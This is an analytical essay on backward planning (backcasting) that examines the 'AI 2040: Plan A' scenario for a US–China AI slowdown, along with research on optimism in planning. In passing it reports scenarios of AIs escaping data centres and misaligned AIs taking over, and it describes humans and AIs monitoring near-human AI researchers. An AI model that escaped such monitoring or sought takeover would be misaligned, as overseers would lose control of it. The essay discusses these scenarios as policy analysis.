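# How planning backward from an AI goal can make it look reachable, and how to check such plans

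## Goal-led pathways and the claims they make

Backcasting is a planning method in which people describe a future they want and then work backward from it, step by step, to the present. The result is a goal-led pathway, a sequence of steps that would lead from the present to that future. John Robinson coined the term in 1982 for energy policy analysis, and in *Futures under glass* (1990) he proposed the method for national environment and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead. Some people plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. They start with an outcome, such as an international slowdown or a solution to a technical safety problem, and work out what would have to happen first.

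A forecaster extends past and present data forward and gets a future as the result, while a backcaster starts from the future, as Leif Thomas Olsen explains in *Backcasting*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA). Kok et al. (2011) say that backcasting scenarios are often value-laden, and mostly either optimistic or pessimistic. That is not a flaw in itself, since people who want to find a route have to say where they want to go.

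Suppose two friends want to open a bakery on 1 September. Working backward, they find that the health inspector must approve the kitchen by mid-August, the builders must install the ovens by the end of July, the landlord must sign a lease by April, and the bank must approve a loan in March. They learn that the loan application is urgent. But they derived the March date from the opening date, without using any information about the bank. A forecaster would ask how long the bank took over its last fifty small-business loans and how many it refused, and might predict that the bakery will open in January or never open.

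Motivated reasoning is the habit of reaching the conclusion one wants by testing welcome evidence less strictly than unwelcome evidence. A person can do this sincerely, asking only whether what she hopes for could be true but whether what she fears must be true. Motivated path-finding applies the same habit to a plan, when someone chooses or judges the steps of a pathway more leniently because she wants its goal or its policy. Backcasting leaves room for this because the planner can fill every gap in the sequence with whatever the goal needs. For example, friends who are set on September will find it easy to believe that a bank can decide in three weeks.

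People who teach the method know about the problem. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) warns in its guidance that optimism bias can affect people even when they work backward, and tells planners to map a range of possible futures in a separate exercise first. Olsen's version of backcasting includes a partial remedy. The planner works out what each group whose help the plan needs would have to believe in order to act, which the two friends never did for the bank, and then designs incentives to match.

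### Four claims in one pathway

Someone who lays out a pathway may be claiming any of four things:

1. The goal is possible.
2. The steps would lead to the goal if people took them.
3. People are likely to take the steps.
4. Working for those steps is the best use of effort now.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Other bakeries in similar towns show that a bakery can survive in such a place. A builder's schedule helps to show that the steps fit together. Only the bank's lending habits bear on whether the loan will come. Whether the friends should spend their spring on any of this depends on what else they could do with it, such as running a market stall. It is easy to mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for another. For example, a cautious relative asks whether the bank will lend, the friends show him the builder's detailed schedule, and he goes home reassured, even though the schedule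 is not evidence about the loan.

A poor score on one claim also doesn't settle the others. An unlikely plan can still be the best use of effort if the stakes are high and effort improves the odds. Effort can also be wasted on a likely plan if it would come about anyway.

### Plan A

Plans for advanced AI rely on a few common terms. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Training produces a new or improved model, and inference means running a finished model to answer users. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a deliberately vague term for AI that can do a wide range of tasks, as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, explained on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026). Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task; Kokotajlo's definition adds that it would be faster and cheaper than they are. AI already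 writes much of the code at the leading companies. If it took over all AI research, each generation of systems could build the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement or, when it happens very fast, an intelligence explosion. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it.

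Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In 2025 it published "AI 2027", a forecast in which a race to superintelligence ends very badly. In July 2026 it published "AI 2040: Plan A", a year-by-year scenario with more than a dozen supplements. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists its six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement, they say it is what they think should happen, "though we think it's plausible enough to aim for".

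The scenario starts from a world on course for superintelligence in 2030. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the new president, whose options range from racing ahead to shutting development down, chooses to seek a deal with China to slow AI research under mutual inspection, and China agrees.

The deal depends on accounting for chips. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but is not a listed author, explains how this works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The Plan A team estimates that this search would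 find 98.5 per cent of them. Both countries then move their chips into licensed data centres, which auditors from the other side may inspect. The technology to monitor these sites does not exist yet, but Alexander estimates that it is one to two years away.

Companies publish what happens in the data centres where they do research and train models, but conversations with customers stay private. The builders limit the bandwidth between chips in inference centres to stop anyone from training models there. If the deal collapses, either government can destroy the data centres built since it began, either through kill switches or by force, since the American ones are in Mongolia and the Chinese ones are in Canada. Without an option like this, a renewed race would start with far more compute than the world had in 2029. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he guesses that a hundred times the compute would make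 research about ten times faster.

In the early 2030s both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, and in the middle of the decade they pause near the level of top human experts. By 2036–37, according to the summary accompanying Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo, only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work, and a citizens' dividend supports the population. Meanwhile, huge numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment in guarded data centres, where other AIs and humans monitor them. Around 2040 humans judge the problem solved, aligned AIs take charge of last-resort safeguards such as control of nuclear weapons, and the move to superintelligence follows.

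The plan sets the slowdown at about a decade because, Alexander explains, a long delay has dangers of its own. Arms control agreements lapse, as New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, did in 2026. A government that had hidden the missing 1.5 per cent of chips could eventually build something dangerous with them. Chips and algorithms also improve, until a small laboratory can do what once took a data centre the size of a city. The length of the slowdown therefore reflects how long the deal might hold as well as how long alignment might take, and the deal might not hold long enough. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he is not sure a decade would be enough. If it isn't, the plan allows the pause to continue, and the authors stress that its dates are provisional.

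Of the four claims, the authors plainly decline to make one. Greenblatt wrote that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile, a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Kokotajlo made the same separation in Axios' *First look*: he thinks it good to recommend what would work even to an audience that probably won't listen. (The authors' own odds are well below even.)

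Within the story, the different kinds of claim are harder to tell apart. The scenario assumes that the American government follows the authors' advice, as Kokotajlo acknowledged to Lawfare. Other countries have to behave believably, which includes thwarting America when that serves their interests. So when the president proposes a deal and China accepts it, the story presents both as events, although only the acceptance is a prediction and the proposal is an assumption. Richard Ngo, who gave the authors critical feedback on drafts, found it hard to tell which parts were aims and which were there for realism. Séb Krier, a critic who once worked on AI for the British government, objected that scenarios blend description, prediction and recommendation. The team largely conceded this in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. They wished they had done better, and pointed to a supplement, "Plan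 A Assumptions", that they had written partly to address the problem.

This blending makes it easy to read evidence for one claim as evidence for another. According to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and the first monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars. If those figures are right, inspectors could probably catch large-scale cheating at a bearable cost. That supports the claim that the deal would work once in force, but it is much weaker evidence that two hostile governments would let the inspectors in, because cheap verification removes only one reason to refuse. Dave Friedman makes this objection in the title of his critique, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The title is a sound warning to readers, but it goes too far as a criticism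 of *AI 2040*, which argues separately that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is behind in the race.

The same mistake can also make a plan look less achievable than it is. Marius Hobbhahn, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, noticed that he had gone from "too many low probability things have to go right" to "unrealistic", when the better conclusion was that the problem is hard. He was right to catch himself, but low odds still matter when comparing the plan with other uses of the same effort. So do the effects of trying and falling short. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives reasons to expect that attempting the plan would defeat its authors' own goals, which could be true even if the complete plan would succeed. Greenblatt, however, thinks Plan A is reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation. This disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether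 to work for the plan.

### Why people write goal-led plans

Before Plan A, its authors made the general case for this kind of writing in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. They think many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. One of their examples is "Win the AI race against China", which leaves out what happens after the win. They found a similar gap in their own draft, in which they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI reached a certain level of coding skill. Much of the technology for verifying such a pause did not exist, so they put a crash programme for verification earlier in the story and changed their current policy priorities to match.

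This is a proper use of backcasting, because working backward from the goal exposed a requirement that nobody had planned for. Motivated path-finding can also enter at this step. The crash programme is in the story because the goal required it, and that isn't evidence that engineers could finish it in time.

A written plan also gives critics something definite to attack, such as its order of events, which an abstract call for international cooperation would lack. In Plan A, almost no important domestic regulation happens until the deal with China. After publication, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regretted this order and that serious domestic rules would probably make a deal more likely.

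Krier doubts that the discipline achieves much, because he thinks it is easy to design a scenario that subtly favours a particular outcome. The authors reply that it is very hard to do so coherently, and that they often had to drop ideas that clashed with other parts of the story. Both can be right, because a demand for coherence catches steps that contradict one another but misses steps that are consistent and all slightly too optimistic. The AI Futures Project concedes that a plausible scenario is not enough to show that a policy is good. It compares the scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which is fair to require but is not by itself a reason to award the contract. It also warns that authors who have imagined a future in detail may overrate its chances.

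The remaining argument, which Alexander borrows from the economist Milton Friedman, is about timing. Friedman held that real political change comes only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape the future. On this view, Plan A can be worth writing even if no government would adopt it now. This is a reason to have a good plan ready, but it doesn't show that the plan should be Plan A. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement accepted the argument entirely but still rejected Plan A, because they thought it does too little to stop researchers from finding learning algorithms that need hardly any compute.

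Whether a plan is worth keeping depends largely on its weakest steps, where four faults are common. An unexplained step, often called a "miracle" step, has no support except that the goal needs it. Assumed cooperation means that the plan relies on help from people whose interests lie elsewhere. A Semafor journalist was pointing to this when he wrote that Plan A reads a bit like a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly come together. In a compressed timetable, institutions finish their work in the time the goal leaves them rather than the time it usually takes, like the bank that must decide by March. Missing opponents are the easiest fault to overlook, because a planner who works backward lists only what the goal requires. The café across the street from the new bakery may well cut its prices in August, but the friends' calendar leaves this out because opening on 1 September doesn't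 require it.

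## How much optimism comes from planning towards a goal

A reader who knows only that planners worked backward from their goal has some reason to be careful, but less than one might think. In experiments, people who plan backward are often less optimistic about when they will finish a task, but more confident that they will reach their goal. Imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Experts also tend to give higher odds to futures they would like, although it is hard to show that they do so because they like them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and survey panels, so applying it to a treaty between the United States and China is a large extrapolation.

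### The planning fallacy

People often underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer in the past. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. As Wiese, Buehler and Griffin explain in *Backward planning* (2016), people misjudge completion time, the date they will finish, much more than performance time, the hours of work they will put in. Completion time also depends on interruptions, other duties and procrastination. The bakers may know that an oven takes two days to install but still be wrong about which month the builders will arrive.

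Part of the optimism comes from how people predict when they will finish a task. They usually imagine the steps from start to end and see what date they reach. This imagined sequence is simpler than real life, and because people plan to succeed, it mostly consists of things going right and leaves out interruptions such as illness.

Adding detail to a plan doesn't reliably make predictions more realistic. Breaking a task into parts helped in some experiments but made no difference in others, and asking for a detailed, concrete plan has sometimes made people more optimistic. Reminders about possible obstacles have also had mixed results. Wiese and colleagues suggest that people who want to finish soon may find reasons to dismiss the obstacles, which would be motivated path-finding in a task as small as writing an essay. So the detail in Plan A's scenario doesn't by itself make its dates more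 believable. Its supplements may contain good arguments for the dates, but a reader has to check that separately.

### Planning backward and finishing dates

Project managers often recommend backward planning to get realistic dates. Wiese and colleagues were the first to test this. In four experiments, they randomly assigned people to plan a task backward from the end, forward from the present, or in no set direction, and then asked them when they expected to finish.

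In the first experiment, 232 students imagined that it was two o'clock on a Saturday and that they had to be ready for a dinner date at eight. They filled in a timeline in half-hour steps, which for the backward planners ran from eight o'clock down to two. Students in the second experiment imagined a twelve-page paper due in two weeks, with extra marks for every day they handed it in early. The last two experiments used real projects that the participants chose themselves and hoped to finish as soon as possible, such as an essay, a wedding slideshow or a bathroom renovation. Each time, the backward planners expected to finish with less time to spare before the deadline:

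| Task | People | Planned backward | Planned forward | No set direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined date | 232 | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Imagined paper | 136 | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Students' own projects | 147 | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Online participants' own projects | 187 | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

A later predicted finishing date isn't necessarily more accurate, so in the fourth experiment the researchers wrote to everyone again two weeks later. Of the 187 participants, 161 replied and 125 had finished. On average, these 125 had expected to finish 3.25 days before the deadline but finished 2.15 days before it. They predicted their working hours almost exactly (17.4 hours expected, 17.3 worked). On average, the forward planners finished 1.9 days later than they had predicted, and the people with no set direction finished 1.2 days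 later. The backward planners' predictions were off by only 0.2 days, which is statistically indistinguishable from no error. The comparison leaves out the 36 people who replied but hadn't finished, who had presumably been among the most over-optimistic.

Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning made people predict later finishes without a matching change in when they finished. But among those who finished, the backward planners had predicted finishing 2.8 days before the deadline, almost the same as the 3.0 days predicted by people given no set direction. Their error was smaller mainly because they finished nearly a day earlier (2.6 days before the deadline against 1.8). With about 40 people in each group, this could be chance, and the full group of 187 did show the difference in predictions. Still, it leaves some doubt about whether backward planning makes people more realistic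 or better at getting the work done. Only greater realism would help a reader decide whether to believe someone else's plan.

The researchers think that working backward interrupts the smooth story of success, so that people notice obstacles they would otherwise skip. Backward planners did expect more obstacles in the date and paper experiments, but not in either experiment with real projects. (In a pooled analysis the researchers report an overall effect on obstacles. However, the effect sizes they list there for the fourth experiment nearly duplicate those of the first, and they don't fit the fourth experiment's own averages.)

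Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting number. A person who starts planning at the deadline may give an estimate close to it. Wiese and colleagues doubt that anchoring explains the whole effect, but they could not measure how much it contributes.

If anchoring is even part of the cause, the result could reverse for a plan like Plan A. The students' deadline was the latest they could finish, so a pull towards it would have made their guesses later and more realistic. The date in a goal-led pathway is usually when its authors want something to happen. If negotiators would need until 2033 to agree on the inspections that the plan requires in 2029, a pull towards 2029 would make a planner's guess less realistic.

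The experiments couldn't have detected this, because they excluded almost all predictions of failure. In the paper task, the possible answers ran from today to the due date, so nobody could predict finishing late. In the experiment with students' own projects, the researchers excluded 17 people who predicted that they would miss their deadline. The experiments studied when people who expected to finish on time would finish, whereas the main doubt about Plan A is whether the deal would happen at all.

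### Planning backward and confidence

Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) came closer to that question in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* by asking people how strongly they expected to reach their goals. They ran five studies with about 300 university students, according to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*. In one, 44 undergraduates arranged the same 15 activities, such as reading a chapter or reviewing key concepts, into a plan for a coming exam, and half of them planned backward. Across the research, people who planned backward for complex goals were more motivated, felt less pressed for time and had higher expectations of success than forward planners.

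Ünlü's master's thesis, *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning* (2024), reviews the experiments and reports that backward planning increased students' motivation when they planned for a final exam but not for a simpler midterm. When students planned for a real exam, those who planned backward got better marks than those who planned forward, although both groups had aimed for similar marks.

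The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* offers the explanation that someone who starts from the goal assumes her efforts succeeded, while someone who starts from the present has to think through the obstacles that might stop her. This is nearly the opposite of what Wiese and colleagues believe about obstacles, so at least one of the accounts must be incomplete. The findings don't conflict, though. A student who works backward from an exam can become less optimistic about her timetable, concluding that she will finish revising only the night before, and still become more optimistic that she will pass. Both predictions may be right, since the backward planners did get better marks.

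The student's confidence is partly self-fulfilling because she does the revising herself, but the bakers can't make the bank lend by feeling motivated. A laboratory's technical research plan is more like the student's, at least where the laboratory's own effort limits progress. Plan A is more like the bakers' plan, because enthusiasm might help its authors write better supplements but won't change what the Chinese government wants.

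The effect of backward planning on goals that are years away is also unclear. Wiese and colleagues guessed that it would help most with distant projects, but none of their tasks ran for longer than about a month. In *Started from the future now we're here* (2019), a thesis that Buehler supervised, Boulton asked undergraduates to describe a short-term or long-term vision of their ideal future self and then plan how to get there. Over three studies, she found some evidence that planning backward raised overall motivation for short-term visions, but no evidence that it did for long-term ones. Because the results were inconsistent, she advised companies to be cautious about promoting such exercises.

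Ünlü had people plan an event that was either one month or six months away. Those who planned backward were more confident of success, particularly at six months, but their plans seemed no clearer to them than forward planners' plans did. The worry is that a goal-led pathway could also raise confidence without making the plan clearer. However, this evidence comes from a single thesis, and six months is much shorter than the time covered by a pathway to 2040.

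### Imagining a future makes it seem likelier

A backcasting exercise starts by having people imagine that the goal has already been reached. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested how imagining an outcome affects forecasts. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine one of the candidates winning. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In another experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome they had imagined,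 but this made no further difference.

Carroll's interpretation was that people treat an event as likely if it is easy to imagine. Koehler (1991) reviewed the experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and proposed a different account, which fits backcasting rather well. He argued that someone who imagines or explains an outcome temporarily assumes it is true and asks how plausibly it accounts for the evidence. Doing this changes how she frames the problem, what information she looks for and how she weighs it, and she neglects the alternatives. If Koehler is right, any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

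So people can overrate a plan even if they don't want its outcome. An indifferent analyst hired to write Plan A could overrate it simply from spending months imagining that the deal had worked. Experiments therefore support the AI Futures Project's own warning about this effect, even for authors with no stake in the policy.

The same effect applies to gloomy scenarios. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained in writing why the patient might later do something, such as commit suicide. They rated the event as likelier afterwards, even though they knew it was hypothetical. In another experiment, people who had explained a made-up social theory remained more confident in it a week later. Someone who has just read "AI 2027" can expect its disastrous ending to feel more probable for a while,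 whether or not it is. This matters when comparing plans, because a vivid catastrophe makes the plan that avoids it look better.

Hirt and Markman also tested a remedy in three experiments. They asked people to explain either one outcome of an event or two different ones, and then to judge how likely the outcomes were. People who had explained two outcomes gave less biased judgments, even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first. They had also begun to consider possibilities they had not been asked about. The remedy's effect depended on whether people found the alternative plausible.

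For Plan A, a suitable alternative would be a story in which the US and China sign the deal and it then plausibly breaks down, perhaps because each side slowly restricts what the other's auditors may see. Planners do something similar in a premortem. A story in which nobody signs would help a reader judge whether the deal will happen, but not whether it would last. A deliberately weak failure story, included only to be dismissed, probably wouldn't help with either.

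### What experts want and what they expect

Students might simply be bad at forecasting, so studies of expert panels are a useful comparison. In a Delphi study, researchers ask a panel about possible future developments, show the members a summary of everyone's anonymous answers, and let them revise their own over several rounds. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six such studies. Panel members systematically rated desirable developments as more probable than neutral ones, and undesirable developments as less probable. The gap narrowed over the rounds but did not always close.

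Ecken and colleagues are most concerned about panels whose members share a strong wish. If half of a panel hopes for a development and the other half fears it, their errors may roughly cancel, but this doesn't happen when the members all want the same thing. People who volunteer to review a plan for slowing AI down are likely to want AI to slow down, and the reviewers of a plan for winning the race are likely to want to win it. Favourable odds from either group therefore deserve less weight than the number of reviewers would normally justify.

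Kauffeld, Tartler and colleagues (2022) report a single Delphi study in *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*. They put open questions to 460 people, held workshops, and wrote 35 scenarios about working away from the office. Then 108 people who worked at least partly from home rated how desirable each scenario was, how common it already was in 2021, and how common they expected it to be in 2030. Desirability correlated at 0.33 with the ratings for 2021 and at 0.43 with the ratings for 2030, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

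Wishful thinking may explain part of the higher figure, since facts constrain people's ratings of the present more than their ratings of the future. But employers may also adopt the arrangements that their staff like, in which case the popular scenarios will spread and the respondents who expect this are right. People may also come to like what they already expect. The choice of scenarios matters too. One of the 35 describes software that photographs employees through their webcams every ten minutes. It was the most disliked scenario and among the rarest in 2021, which raises the correlation, but people can dislike it and notice that it is rare without being biased. The respondents also expected it to become more than three times as common by 2030 (from 8 to 27 per cent), which simple wishful thinking would not produce.

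To show that people's wishes affect their estimates, researchers would have to change what people want and see whether the estimates change too, for example by promising a random half of them a prize if the event happens. Alternatively, they can wait until 2030 and check whether the errors lean towards the scenarios people liked. Some of the same doubts apply to Ecken and colleagues' finding, since desirable developments may actually be more likely. The gap narrowed over rounds, which suggests that some of it was error, but panel members might also have moved towards the group's answer just because it was the group's.

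*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) gives a stronger reason for caution. Much of the evidence that people are optimistic by nature comes from studies in which participants compare their own risk of some misfortune with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The average answer is usually below zero, which looks like optimism because it seems that most people can't be safer than average.

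Most people can be right when they say that their risk of a rare misfortune is below average. Suppose that 6 per cent of people will get lung cancer, and that everybody knows whether they will be among them. Asked to compare their risk with the average person's, the 6 per cent circle +3, the top of the scale, and the other 94 per cent circle −1, slightly below average. The average answer is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, so the group looks optimistic even though every member knows the truth. This happens because the scale doesn't go high enough for the 6 per cent to offset everyone else. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for this and for related statistical problems, and no optimism remained. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones.

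This removes a well-known piece of evidence that people generally believe what they would like to be true. It doesn't affect the evidence for the planning fallacy, which comes from comparing predictions with what later happened, or Carroll's experiments, in which the students didn't choose what to imagine. Motives may still have some influence, since Wiese and colleagues cite earlier research in which people underestimated completion times more when they were motivated to finish early. Still, a critic who accuses planners of wishful thinking is relying on the weakest part of this evidence. It is safer to say that the planners began by assuming success and then spent a long time working out the details.

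### From essays to treaties

None of these studies shows how much to discount a plan. We can't work out the right correction for a decade of diplomacy from people who were 1.1 days too optimistic about a project of a week or two. Wiese and colleagues also left open whether backward planning helps groups, and plans for advanced AI, including Plan A, are usually group work. A group may catch errors that one person would miss, or its members may all make the same errors.

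The reason people finish late probably does apply to plans for governments. Participants in the fourth experiment predicted their own working hours well but misjudged when they would finish, which also depends on everything else that happens. In a plan for governments, almost every step depends on what other people do, such as voting for a law, building a monitoring device or admitting inspectors. Students have also handed in essays before and could use that experience to correct their guesses. No one has ever run an inspection regime for AI chips, so even a planner willing to correct her guesses has less experience to draw on.

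The effect of imagining is the likeliest to apply directly, since Carroll's students had no more control over the election than most readers have over Chinese policy. Its size is another matter. A specialist who has studied arms control for twenty years has more knowledge to set against a vivid story than an undergraduate has, but the authors of a long scenario have also spent far more time imagining it than any participant in these experiments. (All of this concerns honest error. Promoters who misstate a plan's prospects on purpose are a separate problem.)

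A fair amount of suspicion before reading the details would lead a reader to look for an estimate of success by someone who started from the present, and for a believable account of how the plan might fail, but not to reject the plan. Plan A puts its own chances well below even, so planning towards the goal didn't lead to an expectation of success. But a person can doubt a plan as a whole and still be too optimistic about many of its steps, especially if she has never had to ask what supports each one apart from the goal.

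## Finding the steps a pathway does not explain

To find out what supports each step of a pathway other than the goal, a reader first has to rewrite the pathway as a list of changes from one state of the world to the next. For example, "China accepts the deal" becomes "the Chinese government goes from keeping foreigners out of its data centres to admitting American inspectors". This shows how much has to change.

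For each change, the planner writes down who acts, what power they have to do it, why they would want to, how their action would bring the change about, and what evidence supports these answers. The goal can't be used as an answer. Suppose the two friends fill in a row for their bakery loan. The bank makes the loan, it has the money, it wants the interest, and it lends once a loan officer has approved their accounts. But their only evidence that it will lend in March is that they want to open in September, so they should mark the loan as an unexplained step.

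The state of the world after each change should also match the state before the next one. Where it doesn't, the planner has left out a step. One reader described such a gap in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. The story moves from an election about AI in 2028 to a president who offers China a deal in 2029. In between, politicians have to accept that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy. The commenter thinks that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and that candidates competing to be tough on unpopular AI companies might well promise to take them over instead. So the list needs another row for how public anger at AI companies turns into an offer to Beijing.

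Other rows are easy to fill in. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how the two governments find existing chips in the scenario. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $100 million, must declare them. Within a year, the governments account for every company that holds more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute. They can't trace about 1 per cent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners have retired the chips. Satellite images lead them to half of these, and they offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who declares the rest. (Alexander says they find 98.5 per cent, slightly less than in the scenario.) These numbers may be wrong, but a critic can check the reason behind each one.

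Sometimes the planner can supply the support that a marked step lacks. For example, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Luisa Rodriguez suggested to Kokotajlo that Plan A needs monitoring devices that don't exist yet. He said it doesn't, because inspectors could visit the data centres, check that the machines are unplugged, and keep them off for the 6 to 18 months that a crash programme might need to build monitored ones. With this fallback, the devices are no longer a load-bearing assumption, meaning one whose failure would make the whole pathway fail. But the fallback makes a political step harder while easing the engineering, because the president would have to shut down a large and profitable industry for a year or so.

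### Forecast, recommendation or stipulation

A step such as "the president proposes a deal" may be a forecast that he will do it, a recommendation that he should, or a stipulation, which the planner assumes in order to see what would follow. Once the rows are complete, the reader labels each one as a forecast, recommendation or stipulation, because the label determines which objections are fair. A forecast is poor if the event is unlikely even after the earlier steps have happened. A recommendation is poor if the president lacks the power to follow it or if following it would do harm, but it can be good advice even if he will probably ignore it. The planner doesn't have to show that a stipulated event is likely, but her conclusions hold only if it happens.

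Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez a rule for sorting the steps of Plan A into recommendations and predictions. Apart from the main recommendations, every step is by default a prediction of what would happen if people carried those recommendations out. Hamamoto found the same division on the scenario's website, where adopting Plan A is the recommendation and its effects are predictions.

The rule does not allow stipulations, and Plan A relies on a large one, that the American government follows the authors' advice. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls America wise "by narrative fiat". The authors think that a deal like this is unlikely, so they are not forecasting that America will be wise. They can recommend that a government take their advice, but the story depends on a government that takes it, understands it and carries it out well.

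Some sentences need two labels. In the scenario, the American government pays a citizens' dividend and shares some of it with people abroad. According to Hamamoto, Americans receive $45,000 each in 2032 and people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the authors recommend a dividend with some foreign aid but only predict that foreigners would get less. He would like the shares to be equal in the long run. A reader who took the whole passage as advice would think he favours giving foreigners less than a thirtieth of what Americans get. Splitting the sentence into two rows prevents this misreading.

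### The "optimistic forecast" objection

Richard Ngo, a paid critic of the drafts, made this complaint more generally in *Selective Optimism*. He called Plan A an "optimistic forecast", and Mowshowitz agrees. Such a forecast omits both events its writers consider implausible and events they would dislike. Ngo therefore found it hard to separate the Plan A writers' aims from their concessions to realism.

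Ngo's main example is the handover of power to AI systems in 2040. This might be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the good one that is easiest to persuade people to support. Ngo wants a far slower handover. According to Mowshowitz, the authors do too, which would make the date in their title a concession. Ngo fears that this confusion could do political harm, because if even people who worry about AI seem to be asking for a handover by 2040, anyone who asks for a slower one will look unreasonable. He advised the authors to remove all dates after the start of the deal.

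Thomas Larsen, the first listed author, replied as the team did to Krier, by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Mowshowitz adds that every story has to follow one path out of many, and he thinks the alternative, never telling such stories, would be far worse. He would also keep the dates, because critics would mock a plan without them.

Larsen's reply works for people who read the supplement, but few will. Mowshowitz is right that a story has to choose a path, but authors can choose one and still print a label next to each event. Such labels would also give readers more information than Ngo requested. He asked which events the authors want and which they consider realistic, but an event can be both even if nothing in the story causes it.

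### Four steps of Plan A

The table gives the rows for four steps that Plan A depends on. Each row summarizes many events, so the entries are short.

| Step | Who acts, with what power | Motive | Mechanism | Authors' support | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government makes only good choices | Presidents and Congress, who can regulate companies and make agreements | Fear of losing control of AI; worried voters | They adopt Plan A, carry it out well and keep to it until 2040 | Leaders sometimes reverse course after a shock | Stipulation, with a recommendation inside it |
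| The consortium of states reaches wise decisions | Member governments, which regulate their own companies and can threaten one another | Fear of each other's AI | They see all research and bargain over each case | Openness exposes dangerous work; bargaining is better than a race | Forecast; the wisdom is unexplained |
| AI forecasting tools supply political will | Voters, politicians and journalists | Wanting policies that work | They consult AI systems that predict what policies will do | Today's tools could improve a great deal | Forecast; largely a hope |
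| Near-human AIs help to solve alignment | AI systems that do research; people who guard and check them | Developers may not go further until they can show safety; the AIs' motives are uncertain | Guards prevent escapes while the AIs do the research | Huge numbers of fast researchers; extra time if needed | Forecast with stated conditions |

Kokotajlo supports the first step by arguing that what is politically feasible can change. He told Rodriguez that people in Washington know what is feasible now but are poor at predicting what will be feasible after AI has changed things, and that politicians often do the opposite of what they promised two years earlier. His team has also run about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In many of them, leaders let matters get out of hand and then suddenly tried to shut everything down, usually too late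 and often after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre.

This helps to explain why a president might propose a deal. But if politicians reverse themselves so easily, a president elected in 2032 or 2036 could abandon it before the scenario reaches 2040. Something similar happened in roughly two of the exercises. The players had limited compute without making research public, and after a few years they had made little progress on alignment. A new administration then removed the limits and raced ahead, and misaligned AIs took over. Plan A does make research public, so it might have produced more progress by the time a new president takes office. The row still needs to be split into a recommendation, "the president proposes a deal in 2029", and a stipulation, "every later government keeps to it".

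Alexander looks to AI forecasters for the political will to make big domestic changes. He acknowledges that AI systems as able as the best human experts might give America the means to solve its problems but wouldn't make its politicians act. He says the team's "excuse" is a future in which voters, politicians and the media rely on AI advisers to work out what policies would do. He calls this a dream and a hope, though he is speaking for himself and not for the team.

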